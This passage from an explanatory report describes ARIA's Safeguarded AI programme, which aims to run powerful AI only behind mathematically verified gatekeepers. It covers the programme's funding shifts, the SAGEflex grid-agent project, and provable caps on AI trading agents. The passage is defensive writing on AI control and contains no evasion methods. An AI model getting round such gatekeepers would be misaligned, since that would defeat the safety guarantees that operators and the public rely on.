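The largest effort to put the proposal into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple set up at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should run only behind gatekeepers.

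The plan has since changed. In an interview with ARIA (2025), Dalrymple said the agency had stopped a competition for machine-learning research because many of the abilities it was meant to develop now seemed likely to arrive anyway. Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that the £18 million set aside for this work would go to tools that help AI agents write and check proofs. She also thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

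According to the web page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme, the agency also dropped a second round of funding for uses that combine software with physical systems. It is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. These projects could still help markets indirectly, because a trading gate is only as reliable as the software and hardware it runs on. Ammann cites earlier American work in which verified software components, including some on a helicopter, withstood sustained attacks.

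Her list of possible applications includes power grids, transport, supply chains and blockchain software, but not trading. It also includes scientific modelling, including models of whole economies. For these, the aim may have to shift from proving a model correct to proving it consistent. A consistent market model could still be wrong about how many buyers will stay in the market during a panic.

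The project closest to the market problem is SAGEflex, which ARIA funded under the original plan. It studies ways for many learning agents to jointly adjust the supply and use of power at the edges of the grid. The Power Systems Architecture Lab's *ARIA SAGEflex* says a lack of safety guarantees prevents grid operators from adopting such agents. The University of Oxford (2025) described the aim as giving operators the confidence to use them.

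Unlike a proof about a market, a proof about a power grid can rely on the physical laws that govern how power flows and on the conditions an operator sets for the equipment that connects. In share trading, the closest equivalent to a grid operator is a broker with many AI agents on its platform. The broker could cap the combined rate at which its customers' agents sell each company's shares, and prove that they never exceed the cap. To prove a limit on how far the price could fall, it would still need to know how much everyone else might sell and how many buyers would stay in the market.
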